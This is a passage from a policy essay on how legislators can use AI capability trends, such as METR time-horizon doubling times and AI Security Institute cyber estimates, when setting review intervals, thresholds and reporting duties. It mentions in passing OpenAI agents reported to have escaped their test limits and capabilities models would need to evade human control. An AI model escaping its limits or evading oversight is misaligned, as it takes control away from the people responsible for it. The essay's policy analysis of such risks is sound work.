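The usual solution is to put the duty in the statute and make the number easier to change. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but the European Commission can amend that number without a new act. The British government plans a similar approach for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It will consult on technical thresholds and update requirements through secondary legislation, which ministers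 make under powers in an Act, according to MLex's *UK implementation plans for cyber bill include phased new duties* (2026). The bill protects critical services, not AI models, but the same approach would suit a law regulating those models. Legislators give up some control this way, but they could keep more of it by requiring their own approval for each new number.

The same bill also shows that 24 months is realistic. It entered the Commons in November 2025, and Compliance Hub (2026), a trade site, doesn't expect it to have substantive effect until around 2028. MPs were still considering Lords amendments on 24 November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Within about three months of the bill's introduction, the AI Security Institute had cut its estimate of the cyber doubling time from eight months to 4.7. Any number based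 on the first estimate would therefore have been out of date before the bill reached the Lords.

### Reviews, tests and time for defenders

Legislators can work out how often to review a law by deciding how much change they will tolerate between reviews:

review interval = doubling time × log₂(tolerated growth)

If they tolerate eightfold growth, they need a review every 24 months at the eight-month rate and every 11 months at the 3.6-month rate.

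The cyber bill required the Secretary of State to report on how the law was working at least every five years. PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, asked the committee examining the bill to shorten the maximum interval to two years. It cited the eight-month doubling time from the Frontier AI Trends Report, which implies 8-fold growth over two years and 181-fold growth over five. A month later, the estimated doubling time was 4.7 months. At that rate, two years means 34-fold growth, and limiting growth between reports to 8-fold would require a report every 14 months. PauseAI UK had also argued that a report every year or two would be better than one every five years whatever the exact pace, and that argument still holds under the revised estimate.

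Testing budgets also depend on the rate. A new test suite that can measure three more doublings lasts two years at the slowest rate in the table and 11 months at the fastest. Steinhardt (2026) notes in *Building technology to drive AI governance* that METR often spends person-months on a single suite. If a testing body needs a year to build one, at the fastest rate it must start the next suite before finishing the current one. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s.

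To judge how long defenders have before a capability spreads, legislators need to know the lag between closed and open-weight models, not the doubling time. In 2026 the institute put this lag at four to seven months in cybersecurity. If a minister wants hospitals to fix their systems before anyone can download a model able to attack them, the hospitals have about that long after the release of the first closed model with that ability. Passing a law usually takes longer, so the funding and the powers have to exist beforehand.

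A testing team is useful at any of the three growth rates, whereas a detailed rule may suit only one. This favours spending on capacity early. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose avoiding overregulation in the short term while building up government capacity.

### Five ways to state one trend

In METR's reported November results, the best models could complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that length was doubling every 3.6 months. An adviser could present that trend in at least five ways.

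| Form | The trend in that form | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubling time | Task length doubles every 3.6 months | Readers have to do the compounding |
| Yearly factor | Task length grows tenfold a year | Sounds like ten times the ability |
| Milestone with a date | Tasks of a working month by July 2027 | Looks like a prediction |
| Months until | About seven months until tasks of a working month | Goes out of date quickly |
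| Chart on a logarithmic scale | A straight line | Hides how large the growth is |

In experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic, Schonger and Sele (2020, *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*) asked people how much good it would do to slow an epidemic. Most drastically underestimated the number of cases avoided. They made smaller errors when given doubling times instead of growth rates, and the median answer was right when the question was about time gained. This suggests giving legislators doubling times rather than percentages, and expressing differences in months wherever possible.

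In one experiment, people misread a logarithmic chart more often than a linear one. *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020) reports that Americans were shown a chart of deaths and asked which of two weeks had more. With a linear scale 84% answered correctly, compared with 41% with a logarithmic scale. These were members of the public reading about a disease, and legislators with staff might do better, but a logarithmic scale compresses large differences in the same way when the chart shows AI capabilities.

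An ordinary scale misleads in a different way, because it makes steady exponential growth look flat until recently and then steep, no matter when the chart is drawn. If task length grows tenfold a year, last year's best model is a tenth as high on the chart as this year's, and the best model from the year before is a hundredth as high. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, Fox uses both scales and needs the logarithmic one to show that growth sped up in 2024. An adviser should probably use both too, and note beside the logarithmic chart that each step up the vertical axis is a doubling.

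Projected dates need particular care. When the longest horizon was 12 hours, Fox projected that AI would manage "week-long tasks" in 2028, month-long tasks in 2029 and year-long tasks by 2031. Those dates fit a doubling time of seven months if a week means all 168 hours. But most people would take "week-long" to mean a 40-hour working week, which models had reached in METR's tests by November 2026. Fox's main advice, to watch the slope more than the current level, holds up better than the dates.

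A change of pace is easier to see in yearly growth factors than in doubling times. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post, contrasts tenfold yearly growth with about threefold before 2024. The post also forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The reported November figure did not yet show that return.

The choice of measure can change which problem a law seems to need to solve. Suppose a cheap model succeeds on 99% of some task and the best model on 99.9%. The cheap model has almost caught up in success rate, so a legislator might worry about dangerous skills spreading. But the best model completes about 1,000 tasks per failure, compared with about 100 for the cheap one, so the legislator might instead worry about a few rich companies pulling away. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) show in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that many measures with a ceiling are closely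 related to measures without one, and warn that the two kinds may suggest opposing policies. An adviser should choose the measure that matches the harm and explain that choice to legislators.

### Missing units and domains

In December 2025 the UK government announced that the duration of "some cyber tasks" AI could complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months. This claim specified both a unit, task duration, and a domain, cyber. Four months later, two ministers wrote to business leaders about Claude Mythos Preview. Their letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), said the AI Security Institute assessed that "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months", half the earlier figure.

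The new sentence gives neither a unit nor a domain. Capabilities can't be said to double without a unit, and AISI had measured the length of tasks in what it calls "our narrow cyber suite". The letter is about cyber threats, so many of its readers will have assumed the claim was about cyber capabilities. But Computer Weekly repeated it as a claim about frontier model capabilities in general, and a legislator who read only that article might apply it to medicine or office work.

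The ministers' four-month doubling time is also hard to trace. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* gives the institute's February estimate as 4.7 months. The ministers may have rounded it down, or had a newer estimate that included Mythos. Over a two-year bill, doubling every 4.7 months means 34-fold growth, while doubling every four months means 64-fold growth. Their letter doesn't mention that the eight-month figure covered a longer period, so part of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of start date.

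Summaries tend to omit qualifiers. PauseAI UK's evidence quotes the institute's full wording in the body, but its summary refers to "relevant capabilities doubling roughly every eight months", and a busy MP is more likely to read the summary.

A worse mistake is to calculate a rate from one release. When METR published its first result for Claude Opus 4.6, the newsletter The AI Daily Brief ran the headline "Going Vertical" and concluded that horizons were now doubling every month and a half. It compared 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, measured on METR's new task suite, with 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, which had come out about ten weeks earlier and was measured on the old suite. METR later lowered the Opus 4.6 estimate to about 12 hours, with an interval that began at 5.3 hours, which would mean little or no growth since Opus 4.5.

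### A model statement

METR's January 2026 results came with intervals for both the level and the rate, so an adviser could have turned them into something like this:

> In tests by the nonprofit METR, the best AI model of November 2025 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person five hours (95% interval: 3 to 12 hours). Since 2023, the length of software tasks that AI can complete has doubled about every four months (95% interval: 3.5 to 5.3 months). If that pace lasted for the two years this bill may take, the length would grow about 50-fold, with a plausible range of 20-fold to 110-fold, but the pace could change. The tests use tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and AI does worse on ordinary work. For most of the longest tasks, METR estimated the human time rather than measuring it.

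The word "software" is in the same sentence as the doubling time, so anyone who quotes that sentence has to quote the domain too. The interval also appears as growth over the life of the bill, because a legislator can't easily see how much growth differs between doubling times of 3.5 and 5.3 months. An updated version would use METR's November results and their intervals.

Advisers sometimes leave intervals out for fear of sounding unsure. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) found that a numerical range lowered people's trust in a figure only slightly. That small loss is worth accepting, because a figure given with a range is less likely to embarrass the minister after the next revision.

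Legislators also can't tell from a growth rate what difference their vote would make. Sarma and colleagues think officials have underused forecasts partly for this reason, and recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen if a given policy were adopted. For a vote on a testing budget, an adviser could add an estimate of how many months sooner the government would learn of a new capability if it doubled the testing staff.

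### Trends in Parliament, Congress and EU law

Ministers have described trends to the British Parliament mostly in words rather than figures. In a 2025 letter, the UK Government reported a "clear upward trend" in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. On 26 January 2026 Baroness Lloyd, a junior minister, told the Lords that the institute had reported a "sharp rise" over 18 months, with continued growth "almost certain". According to the official record, Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), she gave no figure, although the institute had published several less than six weeks before. A week later Baroness Berger asked when the government expected superintelligence. The minister, Lord Leong, replied that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Hansard, 2026). The institute's measurements neither support nor rule out that opinion.

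Backbenchers have relied on expert warnings too. In Westminster Brief's *AI systems risks*, which reproduces a Lords debate, Lord Fairfax feared there was a "window" of perhaps five years to act, and another peer feared it was shorter, but neither offered a measurement. A House of Lords Library briefing quoted the Frontier AI Trends Report's finding that some capabilities models would need to evade human control "are improving", but the quoted finding did not include a rate.

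PauseAI UK offers a clearer example in its evidence, where it uses a published doubling time to argue for amending a particular clause. The evidence does not show that the trend persuaded anyone.

Committees also need access to the people who measure AI capabilities. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute for its inquiry into AI and the workforce. In September it complained that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months and that the date then offered fell in a recess (Business and Trade Committee, 2026). The chair of the science committee wrote to the AI minister the same month, and the letter began with OpenAI agents escaping their test limits in July (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). An incident is easier to raise than a rate of change because it has a date and someone to question.

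The US annual defence act for fiscal year 2026 told the Defense Secretary to set up a committee by April 2026 that would meet quarterly, assess AI trajectories, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation. LawAI adds that the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee. It also shapes the department's own strategy for advanced AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The officials who judge the pace of AI will therefore also be planning how to use it. Because one report gives only a single estimate, Congress would need a second report that used the same methods to learn whether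 the pace had changed.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of frontier models to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods. This requirement applies to each model separately, so the results will show a trend only if regulators keep them comparable over the years. Steinhardt points out that without reproducible tests, developers largely define how their own systems are measured.

Claims that trend data changed policy mostly rest on timing. Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* reproduces a government statement that lists the ministers' April letter and, a week later, £90 million of new cyber funding. The same worry may have led to both, and officials can't usually arrange that much money in a week. Nguyen and Fithian write that METR's chart helped prompt calls for a slowdown from figures including Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders, but they cite no source. A speech or bill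 that used the chart would show that it had reached those people, but it would be harder to show that it changed their minds, particularly for Bengio, who had been warning about AI for years before the chart existed.

### The comparison with carbon dioxide

Steinhardt makes the most ambitious case for such charts. The Keeling curve, the continuous record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere since 1958, helped lay the foundation for modern climate policy by letting everyone see the problem growing. Steinhardt argues that METR's time horizons could guide AI policy in the same way, since agents that can work unsupervised for a week pose very different problems from agents that can do so for only a few minutes.

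Steinhardt concedes that carbon dioxide was a more natural thing to measure, because scientists understood how emissions lead to warming. Nobody has explained as clearly how a longer time horizon leads to lost jobs or cyberattacks.

Nguyen and Fithian add that a time horizon is a statistical estimate, not a physical quantity, and that other researchers can criticise and improve it. A tenfold rise in time horizon can be a small step for AI on one part of the scale and a large one on another, whereas a part per million of carbon dioxide is the same amount in any year. Gasser (2026) argues in *AI's Measurement Trap* that the competitive pressures that shape AI models also shape the measurements. Developers can train a model to do well on a test, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

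The chart can still be useful to legislators despite these objections, since they already rely on statistical estimates such as inflation and economic growth. Statisticians revise those figures, argue about what belongs in them, and know that people may try to influence them. Governments trust them anyway because an independent office produces them by published methods. A time horizon is more like an inflation rate than a carbon dioxide reading, and it needs the same kind of independent office to produce it.

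The climate record also shows the risk of relying on a chart alone. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, 34 years after the measurements began. Steinhardt's own examples suggest that other kinds of measurement were more directly useful to regulators. Repeatable tests of cars made fuel-efficiency standards possible, and continuous monitoring of industrial emissions made trading in emission permits possible. A chart of frontier AI capabilities can persuade a legislature that it needs a law, but regulators will still need a test they can apply to a particular company's model.

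### Several indicators instead of one

Sarma and colleagues would have decision-makers follow five indicators, each tied to a question on which forecasters disagree.

| Indicator | What to watch | Question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fluid intelligence | Tests of reasoning on unfamiliar problems | Can current methods produce general reasoning? |
| Research automation | The share of AI research that AI does | Will AI speed up its own development? |
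| Economic utility | Productivity and depth of adoption | How fast do new abilities change the economy? |
| Computing investment | Cost of training runs and what they gain | Are the returns to scale shrinking? |
| Sensitive capabilities | Security agencies' tests of cyber, biology and autonomy | Can models carry out dangerous operations? |

Presenting the measures together guards against a fault in any one of them. If the length of tasks AI can complete rose quickly while productivity hardly changed, a legislator would have reason to ask whether the tests overstated AI's capabilities or businesses were slow to adopt it.

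The indicators need frequent updating. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues described models as well below experts on FrontierMath and limited in their ability to carry out complex operations on their own. Both descriptions were out of date by July, after the UN panel reported a score of 88% on FrontierMath and Mythos Preview carried out a simulated network attack.

Sarma and colleagues advise against using the indicators as trip wires for a fixed response. Models have already passed professional exams and saturated tests that were supposed to last for years, but policy has hardly changed. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute what they mean when models reach them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. The RAND study does suggest triggers for rethinking assumptions, such as AI completing several-week software projects by itself. The browser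 and compiler that Cotra pointed to in February 2026 may meet that condition, depending on whether a few impressive examples are enough.

Xavier takes the opposite view and wants controls to tighten automatically when triggers agreed in advance are met. The history that Sarma and colleagues describe gives this view some support. If milestones keep passing without a response, one explanation is that nobody had promised to respond.

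A legislature could make the duty to respond automatic without deciding the response in advance. PauseAI UK's proposed amendment to the cyber bill does roughly this. The Secretary of State would publish criteria for a significant change in AI capabilities, and would have to give Parliament an interim report once the AI Security Institute found that models had met them. Parliament could then decide what to do. The amendment's weak point is that it allows twelve months for the report. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow almost sixfold in that time, so a deadline of two or three months would be better.
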